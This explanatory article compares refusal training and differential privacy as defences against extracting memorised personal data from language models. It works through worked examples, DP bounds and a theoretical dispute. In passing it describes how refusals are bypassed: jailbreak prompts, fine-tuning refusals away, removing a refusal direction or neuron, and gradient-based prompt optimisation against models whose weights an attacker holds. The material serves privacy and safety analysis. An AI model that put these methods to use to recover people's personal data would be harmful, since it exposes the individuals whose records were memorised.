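# Differential privacy and refusal training as safeguards against extracting personal data from language models with optimised prompts

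## Background: memorised personal data and two ways to protect it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on up to trillions of words, mostly from the web, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and other personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that identifies a person or belongs to one. Models memorise some of this material and can repeat it to anyone who prompts them in the right way. Developers have two safeguards against this. Refusal training teaches an already trained model to decline certain requests, including requests for personal data. Differential privacy (DP) is used earlier, during training, and limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the model. Attackers can automate the search for a prompt that works, using the model's outputs or internals as a guide. This is called prompt optimisation, and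 the two safeguards differ greatly in how well they resist it.

### From training text to model output

Suppose that a rowing club's web page carries the line "Ilse Varga, treasurer, 555-0147". (The person and the number are invented.) A crawler copies the page into a training corpus, and software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; assume here one token per digit. For each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to raise the probability of the token that did come next. As Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, set it out, the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

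Pr(w₁, …, wₙ) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that product, so a token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model predicts it well, but a lot if the prediction is bad.

Most of the club's page is easy to predict from general knowledge of English and of club web pages, but the phone number isn't. If the model gives each digit one chance in ten, the seven digits together have a probability of one in ten million. General knowledge can't improve on that, because no rule leads from Ilse Varga to 0147. The model can only reduce the loss on those tokens by storing them, and each time the line comes up in training, the update moves the weights slightly towards doing so. Once every digit has a probability of 0.99, the model follows the words "Ilse Varga, treasurer," with the full number about 93% of the time. Lukas and colleagues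 point out that memorising every record would be the optimal solution to the training objective. Real models don't have the capacity for that, so they memorise a fraction.

The size of this fraction depends on the test. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, proposed a definition that later studies adopted. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token string p directly followed by s, and the model, given p, produces s when it picks the most likely token at every step. Running this test requires the training data, which an attacker usually doesn't have. In a stricter sense, extraction means recovering a string that the attacker did not already know. The test therefore measures how much a model has memorised, which may be much more than an outsider can extract.

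Carlini and colleagues ran this test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters (weights), using a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. A tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points. To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, a family of similarly sized models trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of comparable size. The GPT-Neo models seldom reproduced strings with only a few copies in the corpus, but did so far more often when there were hundreds of copies. The largest model reproduced 33% of the sample when prompted with 50 tokens of context and 65% when prompted with 450.

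*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the effect of size. It found that the total amount a model memorises levels off near a fixed capacity, which is divided evenly among the items in its training data. Each item's share is therefore larger in a larger model and smaller in a larger corpus. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested both effects by planting made-up biographies in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each biography between 0 and 256 times. The larger models memorised biographies from fewer copies. The same number of copies led to less memorisation in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them.

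Phone numbers are among the harder things for language models to memorise. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, checked by hand 483 real email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from a public training corpus, then prompted the open Pythia models with the text that preceded each one. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The rate was nearly 20% for email addresses but only 3 to 5% for phone numbers, with no clear trend across model sizes. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a much higher rate for synthetic records, each made up of an email address, a phone number and an account ID. The training data held three copies of each record, and the model returned the whole record 77% of the time when given the request that had accompanied it in training. The two results are compatible, because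 a phone number that appears once in a huge crawl is a different case from one that recurs in a fixed context which the prompt then reproduces.

The number of copies also doesn't fully determine whether a model memorises personal data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes personal data in document headers that the model memorised only at a learning rate ten times larger, even though it was among the most frequent text in the corpus, apparently because the headers were irrelevant to the task. Still, a model will probably not output Ilse Varga's number if it appears on only one page, but it may well do so if forty newsletters and directories have copied the line.

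### Refusal training

A freshly pretrained model continues text. Asked for Ilse Varga's number, it will produce whatever seems likely to follow the question, which may be the number. Developers then train the model further. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) divides this training into supervised instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI and preference-based optimisation. In supervised tuning, the model trains on example conversations in which the reply to a harmful or intrusive request is a polite refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and updates favour those that score well on a reward based on human preferences. Both methods change the weights, but only to improve the model's replies to requests. Neither tests whether 0147 is still the most likely continuation of the club's contact line, or penalises the model if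 it is.

Safety training can change a model quite narrowly. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), most of the difference it makes to a model's output falls on the first few tokens of the answer. This is partly because people who write example refusals for training start with "I cannot" rather than writing half of a harmful answer and then breaking off. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what it would have written after one. The change can also be narrow inside the network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* cites earlier work in which a single direction in a model's internal activations strongly controlled refusal. Removing that direction stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Shallow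 Alignment* (2026) lists similar findings, including one in which a single neuron was enough to bypass the safeguards.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether stored facts survive post-training. They gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in the United States", and recorded its internal states. Then they gave it a false counterpart and swapped in the recorded states one position at a time, to see which swaps moved the model's output from false towards true. The results map where the model stores the fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps before and after post-training correlated at between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements, while the direction in its internal states that governs refusal had changed. The statements covered facts such as city locations and Spanish vocabulary, which nobody wants a model to withhold, so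 the result may not hold for private phone numbers.

An experiment in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) is closer to the case of Ilse Varga. After a model that had memorised personal data from real emails was instruction-tuned, email addresses became somewhat harder to recover, but phone numbers stayed about as recoverable as before. The comparison is imperfect, because diffusion models fill in gaps in a text rather than writing from left to right, and the tuning was general rather than aimed at refusals. But the result fits the mechanism, since training a model how to answer requests is unlikely to alter its memory of an arbitrary string of digits. Refusal training changes when the model answers, and it can do that without erasing anything.

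### Differential privacy

DP is a property of a procedure, in this case of the whole training run. Call the run M. It takes a dataset D and returns a trained model, and it involves chance, so the same D can lead to many different models. Let D′ be a neighbouring dataset, identical to D except for one unit of data. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the usual definition: M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

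Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

In other words, the probability that training on D produces an outcome in S is at most e to the power ε times the probability that training on D′ does, plus δ. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped. S can be any set of outcomes, such as "all models that assign a high probability to 0147 after Ilse Varga's name". If training without her record would rarely produce such a model, training with it can do so only a little more often.

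How much more often depends on ε and δ, which together make up the privacy budget. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2, and more than 22,000 at ε = 10. Ponomareva and colleagues consider the guarantee strong when ε is below 1 and reasonable when it is below 10. This range is so wide that "trained with differential privacy" means little without the value of ε. The second term, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that break the ε bound. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of complete exposure, so the expected number of exposed records is δ times the number of records in the dataset. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ well below 1 divided by the number of records.

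The definition assumes nothing about what else the attacker knows, so the same bound applies to someone who holds every other record in the corpus and someone who holds none. But the guarantee covers only one unit, so its meaning depends on what counts as a unit. The simplest choice is a single training example. A stronger one is the user, meaning all the data that one person contributed. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) explains why the choice is awkward for running text. Basic DP training protects one row of tokens in a batch, so the row length, a technical setting, also determines what the guarantee means. The same ε gives a substantially different guarantee with rows of 32 tokens than with rows of 128.

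*VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a one-billion-parameter model trained with DP from the start, uses a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the unit of privacy. A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one, and repeated copies of a document in the training mix count as separate units. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses a whole document as the unit in its experiments on Wikipedia text, to mirror settings in which each document belongs to a different person.

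A per-sequence guarantee covers Ilse Varga's number if it appears only on the club's page. If it appears on five pages, it occupies five units, and the bound for all five together is weaker. Under this weaker bound, called group privacy, ε grows to kε and δ to k·e^(kε)·δ for k units. With 20 examples from one person, ε = 2 for each example becomes ε = 40 for the person, which is close to meaningless as a bound. A per-person guarantee would avoid this, but it requires a dataset in which every example is labelled with the identity of everyone associated with it, and according to the 2025 guide, such datasets essentially never exist.

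How neighbouring datasets differ matters less. Some authors add or remove a unit, others blank it out, and these two definitions give nearly the same guarantee. A third definition replaces the unit with a different one, and its guarantee is about twice as strong at equal ε.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each weight to predict the batch better. It then moves the weights a small distance in that direction. Nothing limits how much one example can influence the weights. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) modified this procedure to create DP-SGD, which remains the standard method. A step of DP-SGD goes as follows.

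1. The program draws a random batch, in which every example has the same small probability q of taking part.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each example, where ordinary training needs only the average over the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 8 shrinks to an eighth of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
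4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and moves the weights by that amount times the learning rate.

Clipping has to come before the noise. Without clipping, a single unusual example could change the sum by an arbitrarily large amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide the change. With clipping, the club's contact line can change the sum by at most C, however badly the model predicted the digits. The model can still learn patterns that many examples share, such as that contact lines put a number after a name or that local numbers have seven digits, because the gradients of those examples point the same way and add up. Only one line contributes to learning the digits 0147, and the noise is meant to hide that contribution.

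Every step still leaks a little, and the leaks accumulate. A privacy accountant, a calculation that runs alongside the training, keeps the total. Adding up the ε of each step gives a valid but very pessimistic bound. Abadi and colleagues found a tighter method that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss. In their example, with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, it gives a total ε of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem. The training run is the same in both cases, so the lower figure comes entirely from a better proof. Because ε is an upper limit on leakage, the true leakage may be lower.

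The random draw in step 1 provides much of the privacy protection, as the VaultGemma run shows. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences, 100,000 steps and a noise multiplier σ of only 0.614, and achieved ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. That little noise would protect poorly if every sequence took part in every step. But the dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence has roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any one batch and is used about four times on average over the entire run.

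### What the attacker can see

Attacks on either safeguard depend on how much access the attacker has to the model. The weakest attacker can only send prompts and read replies, like any user of a chatbot. This attacker can still optimise prompts crudely by trying many, scoring the replies, and building on those that came closest. Lukas and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both assume a stronger attacker, who can also see the probability of every possible next token. Such an attacker can compare candidate phone numbers for Ilse Varga even if the model never prints one, and can tell whether a small change of wording has made a given answer more likely. The strongest attacker has the weights, like anyone who downloads an open model, and can compute gradients. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights to fit a text, and an attacker can use the same calculation to adjust a prompt until a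 desired output becomes more likely.

Attackers also differ in what they know beforehand. Lukas and colleagues distinguish an attacker who has no knowledge of the training data, one who has the text around a missing detail, and one who also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer. Prior knowledge made a large difference in Wei and colleagues' models. With most of a biography in the prompt, attackers inferred the missing details from the 8-billion-parameter model with close to 100% accuracy after just 16 copies in the smaller corpus, but accuracy fell steeply when the prompt contained only the name.

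Abadi and colleagues designed DP-SGD to protect against the strongest of these attackers, who knows the full training procedure and has the model's parameters. The standard analysis even assumes that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every training step. Refusal training has no comparable analysis, and someone with the weights can weaken it through further training, without a specially designed prompt. It is harder to judge what an attacker who has only prompts can do to each safeguard. A jailbreak, a prompt that makes a refusal-trained model comply with a request it was trained to decline, acts on the model's responses, as refusal training does, whereas DP acts on what the model learns, and that learning is finished before the attacker writes a prompt.

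## Proofs: what a prompt can recover from a privately trained model

### Why prompts fall under the guarantee

A DP guarantee applies to the model weights that training produces. Nothing an attacker later does with those weights can weaken the guarantee, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Take one prompt and one reply. The reply depends on the prompt, on the weights, and on the random numbers that the system uses to pick each token. Those random numbers have nothing to do with the training data, so fix them for now, along with the prompt. The reply is then a function g of the weights alone. Choose any set T of replies, say "all replies that contain 0147", and let S be the set of all weights for which the reply falls in T. The reply falls in T exactly when the weights fall in S, so

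Pr[g(M(D)) in T] = Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ = e^ε Pr[g(M(D′)) in T] + δ

The inequality in the middle is the definition of DP, which holds for every set S. It holds for each choice of random numbers, and therefore on average over them, so the replies have the same (ε, δ) guarantee as the weights. Anything computed from a DP output without further access to the private data keeps the guarantee, which is called the post-processing property.

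Prompt optimisation adds more steps of the same kind. The first reply is a function of the weights and some random numbers. The second prompt depends on that reply, so it and its own reply are also functions of the weights and random numbers, as are all later prompts and replies. An attacker who holds the weights can compute how the probability of a phone number changes with each token of the prompt, but that gradient is also a function of the weights. The entire search, including the final guess, is therefore a single function g, and the inequality has no term for the number of queries or the computing time. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) likewise describes DP guarantees as holding against an adversary with unlimited computing power and access to other datasets.

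The proof also makes the guarantee independent of most differences in the attacker's access. An attacker who sees only next-token probabilities could in principle learn the model's full behaviour by querying every possible context, because the vocabulary and the length of texts are finite. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) uses this fact in one of its proofs. Nobody could make that many queries in practice, but the guarantee would hold even if they did. Stolen checkpoints don't weaken it either. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) explains that the finished model inherits its guarantee, by post-processing, from the noisy gradients, which the analysis already assumes the attacker can see.

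The condition "without further access to the private data" is essential. Some private systems, such as a statistics server that returns approximate counts, keep the data and add noise to each answer. Every answer is a new computation on the records, so the privacy losses accumulate. If each answer is private at ε = 0.1, simple addition guarantees only ε = 10 for a hundred answers. The server's operator therefore has to count queries and eventually stop answering, which is unnecessary for a DP-trained model because it doesn't use the records again after training.

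Che and colleagues prove that several models trained on the same records count as one joint release with a combined, weaker guarantee. A developer who trains a new private model on the same corpus every quarter therefore uses up more of the privacy budget each time, but prompting any one of those models uses up none of it, whatever the prompt.

### Adding refusals and taking them away

Suppose a developer trains a model with DP and then teaches it to refuse, using example conversations that contain nothing from the private corpus. The new weights depend only on the old weights, the conversations and fresh randomness. This is post-processing, so the refusal-trained model has the same DP guarantee as the original model.

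A jailbreak is a prompt to the refusal-trained model, so its result is a function of the new weights and therefore of the old ones. The same is true if an attacker downloads the model and trains the refusals away. At worst, either attacker recovers what the original model would have given them, and the bound already covered that model, which had never learned to refuse anything. However, if one of the refusal-training conversations quotes Ilse Varga's real number to teach the model not to give it out, the guarantee from the first stage of training doesn't cover that use of the number.

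Che and colleagues show that modifying a model without touching its training data can still raise or lower the leak rate for a fixed prompt. They construct a model that reveals a secret only after a reserved trigger token. One modification copies the trigger's continuation to the place where the secret stood in the training text, which raises the leak rate for that ordinary context from almost zero to 1. Another scrambles the trigger's continuation, which lowers the leak rate after the trigger from 1 to almost zero.

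Modifying the model, for example by adding or removing refusal training, can't raise the success rate of the best attack over all possible prompts, because anyone attacking the original model could make the same modification and then attack the result. A test with fixed prompts may still show more leakage after the change, but this would not be evidence that DP had failed.

### From a ratio to a probability

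So far the guarantee only compares how often an attack produces Ilse Varga's number with and without her record in the training data. To get a probability of extraction, we also need to know how often the attack would produce the right number without her record. That rate is at most the baseline guess rate κ, the chance of guessing the secret within the allowed number of guesses when the model has not trained on it. For one guess at a random nine-digit number, κ is one in a billion.

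The derivation allows for the strongest attacker, who has the weights and every record except one. The attacker knows nothing about the secret in that last record except how likely each possible value is. For each value z, let S_z be the set of weights that lead the attack to guess z. By the definition of DP, the probability that training with the record produces weights in S_z is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ.

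Now average over the possible values of z. On the left, this gives the success rate of the attack. On the right is the success rate against a model trained without the record. That model can't depend on z, and neither can a guess based on it, so the guess is right with probability at most κ. Hence

Pr[extraction] ≤ e^ε κ + δ

Under pure ε-DP, where δ = 0, the same reasoning applied to failures gives a second limit. Without the record, the attack fails with probability at least 1 − κ. Training with the record can shrink the probability of failure by a factor of e^ε at most, so the attack still fails with probability at least e^−ε(1 − κ). Both limits hold, so the smaller one counts:

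Pr[extraction] ≤ min(e^ε κ, 1 − e^−ε(1 − κ))

The first limit is lower for secrets that are hard to guess, and the second is lower for easy ones. The two are equal at κ = 1/(e^ε + 1), which is about 12% at ε = 2. A nonzero δ also raises the second limit slightly, to 1 − e^−ε(1 − δ − κ).

The table works this out for an attacker who may make one guess, with δ = 0.

| Secret | ε | κ | e^ε κ | 1 − e^−ε(1 − κ) | Cap on extraction |
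|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 2 | 1 in a billion | 7.4 in a billion | 86% | 7.4 in a billion |
| Random four-digit PIN | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 86% | 0.07% |
| Random four-digit PIN | 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 99.97% | 30% |
| Email address guessable 30% of the time | 2 | 30% | 222% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The guarantee in the first row is strong. No prompt, however an attacker finds it, gives better odds than about one in 135 million. The PIN shows that the customary limit of ε = 10 can be too loose, since even at ε = 8 the proof allows an attack that succeeds almost a third of the time. If every phone number in Ilse Varga's town starts with 555, hers belongs in the same row as the PIN, because the attacker has only four digits to find.

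The email address is the worst case. An attacker who knows her name and her club's usual format already has a 30% chance of guessing it, and the guarantee doesn't rule out a rise to about 90%. These caps are the highest success rates the proof allows, and actual attacks may succeed far less often.

The δ term adds little to the cap in most of these cases, but it can account for almost all of it when a secret is very hard to guess. Google's VaultGemma has δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would raise the cap in the first row from 7.4 to 7.5 in a billion. With δ = 10⁻⁵, a common value in experiments, the cap would be about one in 100,000, more than a thousand times higher.

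The definition of neighbouring datasets matters too. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) proves a tighter limit for the version of DP in which neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record instead of removing it. The formula amounts to multiplying the attacker's odds by e^ε. In the email example, the odds start at 3 to 7. Multiplying them by 7.4 gives about 3.2 to 1, or 76% instead of 90.5%. But a guarantee of ε = 2 for adding or removing a record gives only a weaker guarantee of ε = 4 for replacing one. At ε = 4 the odds formula gives 96%, so switching formulas doesn't improve the guarantee the developer already has.

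### Where the bound comes from

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) arrived at the e^ε κ bound in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* after experiments with image classifiers. Their attacker knew every training image but one and trained a second neural network to reconstruct the missing image from the classifier's weights. The attack worked well against ordinary classifiers but failed against those trained with DP, even at values of ε far too large to stop an attacker from telling which of two known images was in the training set.

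The explanation is κ, the attacker's chance of success without the model. An attacker choosing between two candidates starts at 50%, so even a modest factor can bring the chance close to 100%. An attacker who must reconstruct a whole image starts near zero, and multiplying that chance by a very large factor may still leave it near zero. Balle and colleagues proved that the chance of success is at most κ·e^ε under pure DP. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD doesn't give pure DP, so they also proved a version for Rényi DP, which limits an average of the probability ratio raised to a power rather than the ratio's maximum.

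*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) puts the bound on success in a more general form, 1 − f(κ). If a test for whether a record was in the training data wrongly flags absent records at a rate α, then f(α) is the lowest rate at which it can miss records that were present. An extraction attack can serve as such a test by declaring z present whenever the attack produces z. On average, it wrongly flags absent records at a rate of at most κ, so its hit rate, which is the extraction rate, is at most 1 − f(κ).

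For a guarantee known only by its ε and δ, this reproduces the formulas above. If the exact f of an algorithm is known, the result can be much lower. Kulynych and colleagues apply this to the state-level data of the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau released with ε = 10.6. For the same noise in the released data, an attacker's worst-case gain over the baseline is more than 99 percentage points under a standard conversion from ε, 73 under an analysis by Rényi DP, and 52 with the exact f.

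Theorem 5.1 of Che and colleagues extends the bound to language models. Their attacker may send any number of prompts, choosing each based on earlier replies, and may decode the model's output in any way before submitting a list of up to m candidates. The attack succeeds if the secret is on the list, so κ becomes the total probability of the m most likely values. The theorem assumes that the attacker doesn't already know the secret, and κ is conditional on everything else the attacker knows, including the rest of the training corpus. The bound is again 1 − f(κ), with e^ε κ + δ as its simpler form. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, credit the simpler form to earlier work by Cohen and colleagues, though they argue that DP doesn't bound extraction.

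### Whether any algorithm is that bad

A correct bound can still greatly overstate leakage. Kulynych and colleagues conjectured that their bound was tight in the general case, and Che and colleagues proved a converse, showing that for a dense set of values of κ, some DP algorithm leaks exactly as much as the bound allows.

Their construction for the PIN at ε = 8 is an algorithm that reads the dataset and publishes one four-digit number. If Ilse Varga's record is in the data, the algorithm publishes her real PIN about 29.8% of the time and otherwise draws a number at random. If her record is missing, it always draws at random. Her PIN therefore comes out with probability 0.298 when the record is present and 0.0001 when it is absent, a ratio of about 2,981, or e⁸. Every other number is less likely with the record than without it, by a factor of about 1.4. The algorithm therefore satisfies ε-DP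 with ε = 8, yet an attacker who believes the published number will be right 29.8% of the time when her record is present. This means nobody can prove a lower cap for a random PIN from ε = 8 alone.

In the general version, the algorithm publishes a set of m candidates out of N values, so κ = m/N. This requires all N values to be equally likely, and Che and colleagues leave the question open for a fixed distribution in which some values are more likely than others. An email address is a secret of that kind, so it remains unknown whether any DP algorithm could raise the chance that a single guess is correct from 30% to 90.5%.

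No developer would train a model by publishing PINs, and the converse doesn't show that DP-SGD comes near the cap. Hayes and colleagues studied that question with image classifiers. They replaced the generic formula with a calculation based on the noise that DP-SGD adds, then built an attack to compare with it. The attacker had ten equally likely candidate images, one of which was in the training set, and saw the noisy gradient from every step. At ε = 4, the generic formula gives a cap of 98% for one guess among ten. When each step used 1% of the data, the calculation for DP-SGD gave a cap of about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When each step used 99% of the data, the cap was about 35% and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time.

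So the same ε corresponded to quite different risks, all well below the generic cap. This difference is especially relevant for large language models, whose training usually samples a tiny fraction of the data at each step, although these experiments used small image models and only 100 steps. The attack that came close to the limit also needed all the intermediate gradients, and an attacker who prompts a finished model has much less information. Swanberg and colleagues attacked a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned with DP-SGD through its final weights, and the success rate at ε = 10 was well below their bound.

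Relying on that gap would be a mistake, though, because it reflects the attacks tried so far and a better prompt search might narrow it. The proof is useful because the cap will hold against every future search.

### How hard a secret must be to guess

A developer will often want to start from ε and ask which secrets are safe. Che and colleagues answer this in terms of min-entropy, a measure in bits of how hard a secret is to guess. If the secret's most likely value has probability p, its min-entropy is log₂(1/p). A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits, a random nine-digit number has 29.9, and an email address that an attacker can guess 30% of the time has only 1.7.

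With min-entropy H, each guess is right with probability at most 2^−H, so m guesses give κ ≤ m·2^−H. To keep the risk of extraction at or below a tolerated level τ, it is enough that e^ε·m·2^−H ≤ τ. Taking logarithms gives the threshold

H* = ε log₂ e + log₂(m/τ)

Under pure ε-DP, every secret whose min-entropy meets the threshold H* has an extraction risk of at most τ, the tolerated risk. The threshold rises by about 1.44 bits for each unit of ε, by one bit for each doubling of the number of guesses, and by 3.3 bits for each tenfold cut in τ. For one guess and a tolerated risk of 1%, the threshold is 9.5 bits at ε = 2, which the PIN meets and the email address does not. At ε = 8 it is 18.2 bits, and the PIN falls short too. The nine-digit number still meets the threshold at ε = 8 with a thousand guesses, which raise it to 28.2 bits.

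The number m counts the candidates that the attacker finally submits, not the prompts used to find them. Someone who sends ten million prompts and settles on one answer has made one guess, while someone who collects a thousand candidate PINs and tries each at a cash machine has made a thousand. Limiting login attempts is therefore a practical defence, because it lowers m. Limiting queries to the model doesn't lower m.

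For tolerated risks of up to 50%, the threshold is exact when all values are equally likely. If a PIN-like secret falls below it, some ε-DP algorithm would leak that secret more often than tolerated. In a simulation by Che and colleagues, the leak rate crossed 10% at the predicted 6.77 bits. For other distributions, a secret may fall below the threshold and still be safe, because later guesses are less likely to be right than the first. When δ is above zero, the first term of the bound has to stay below τ − δ, and no amount of entropy can bring the guaranteed risk below δ.

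A secret's format doesn't reveal its min-entropy, which depends on how people choose the secret. Swanberg and colleagues compared random nine-digit numbers with nine-digit numerical passwords. Both have a billion possible values, but people pick passwords such as 123456789, which is known to have been used about 43 million times. For the most exposed secret of each type, the team calculated the largest ε at which an attacker could gain at most 5% of the distance between their baseline and certainty. It was 17.8 for the random numbers, 0.25 for the passwords, and 2.37 for names in a collection of real company emails, where the attacker had the surrounding text as a clue.

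So a value such as ε = 8 can be more than enough for account numbers and far too weak for names in the same corpus. The bound is also an average over the possible secrets, so it can hide large differences between people. Swanberg and colleagues found that at ε = 1 an attacker could gain much less than 5% of that distance for the median password but up to 24% for the most common one.

This argument depends on an accurate estimate of the baseline, κ. Kulynych and colleagues warn that setting it too low makes a release look safer than it is, and they call for baselines that represent realistic threats. The baseline is easy to underestimate for personal data. If forty other members of the rowing club have addresses of the form first name, dot, last name, a model or an attacker can learn that pattern without Ilse Varga's record. DP is not meant to hide it, so the pattern has to count towards κ,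 even if that raises the baseline from 30% to nearly 100% and the bound no longer usefully limits the chance of recovering her address.

### The same secret in several records

The limits above apply to a secret in one unit of private data. For a secret in k records, only the weaker group-privacy bound applies, which comes from removing the records one at a time. Under pure DP, each removal can change the attack's success rate by at most a factor of e^ε, so the first limit becomes e^(kε) κ.

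For the random nine-digit number at ε = 2, the cap therefore grows by a factor of 7.4 with each additional record. It is 22 in a million with five records, still below 1% with eight, 6.6% with nine, and about 49% with ten. At ten records the combined ε is 20, so the one-in-a-billion baseline is multiplied by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

Beyond ten records, the simple product exceeds 100%, but the second limit still applies. With the ten-record cap of 49% as the baseline, the one-record formula gives a cap of 1 − e^−2 × (1 − 0.49), or about 93%, for eleven records. Repeating the step gives about 99% for twelve.

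The δ term also grows with the number of records, k. Che and colleagues replace δ with δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is tighter than the k·e^(kε)·δ given earlier. With ten records at ε = 2, this multiplies δ by about 76 million. At VaultGemma's δ, the term adds 0.8 percentage points to the 49%. At δ = 10⁻⁵, it is more than 700, so the bound no longer limits the probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

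At ε = 2, each additional record containing a secret raises the min-entropy the secret needs by 2.9 bits. For a tolerated risk of 1% with one guess, a secret in ten records needs 35.5 bits, which requires a random number of eleven digits. Phone numbers have far less min-entropy than that. If Ilse Varga's number is on five pages, each in its own unit of privacy, and the attacker has only the last four digits to find, the cap on the attacker's chance of success at ε = 2 is about 90%.

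## A dispute over theory: does differential privacy limit extraction at all?

The proofs above show that DP caps an attacker's chance of recovering a secret at about e^ε times the baseline guess rate. Liu and colleagues cite that bound and print a slightly tighter version, yet they conclude that DP "does not constrain extractability risk". In their view, a model may emit training text freely even if nobody can tell which records it was trained on, and the reverse can also happen. Their conclusion contradicts the proofs less than it seems to, because the two sides count different events as extraction.

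### Games with and without a baseline

Theorists define a privacy attack as a game between a trainer and an attacker. In the game behind DP, the attacker names two records, the trainer tosses a coin and trains on one of them, and the attacker inspects the model and guesses which. Without the model, the guess is right half the time. In the reconstruction game, the trainer draws a record from a known distribution and the attacker tries to name it, so the chance of success without the model is whatever a guess from that distribution achieves. Membership inference, where the attacker judges whether a given record was in the training data, has a baseline of one half. The score in each of these games is the attacker's advantage,

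(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the chance of success without the model and p₁ is the chance with it.

In the extraction game of Liu and colleagues, the attacker sends prompts and wins if the model emits the protected text. The game measures only p₁, the absolute probability of that output, without comparing it to a baseline p₀. DP limits the relative increase in that probability due to one record. The two measures can differ widely in real text. For short fragments of the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, the team compared their probability under GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on the emails. Some fragments were likely both before and after, while others became many times more likely but were still very unlikely to appear.

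They have two reasons for preferring the absolute measure. First, a passage from a famous novel may be easy to predict, but that doesn't make it acceptable to emit. Second, nobody can estimate p₀ accurately for natural language, so a limit on the ratio doesn't give a definite level of risk. The second reason is also a problem for the bounds in the previous section, because they depend on an accurate estimate of κ.

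Their theorem compares two upper bounds. Under pure ε-DP, the advantage in the coin-toss game is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 76% at ε = 2. The chance of extraction is at most e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀), which is the previous section's odds formula rearranged. For a string with p₀ = 50%, this bound is 88% at ε = 2. The bound on extraction is higher than the bound on advantage whenever p₀ exceeds (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1), which is 30% at ε = 2 and below a third for every ε.

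This supports a narrower claim than "does not constrain", since the 88% is itself a limit that DP places on extraction. The gap in this example also comes entirely from the scoring, because only the 76% is measured as a gain over a baseline. Applying the formula for advantage to the 88%, with its baseline of 50%, also gives 76%.

Che and colleagues make the point better with a simpler argument. A program that never reads any data is perfectly private (ε = 0), yet it can still print a string that is easy to guess. So even a privacy budget of zero doesn't stop a model from emitting text it could have produced without the data.

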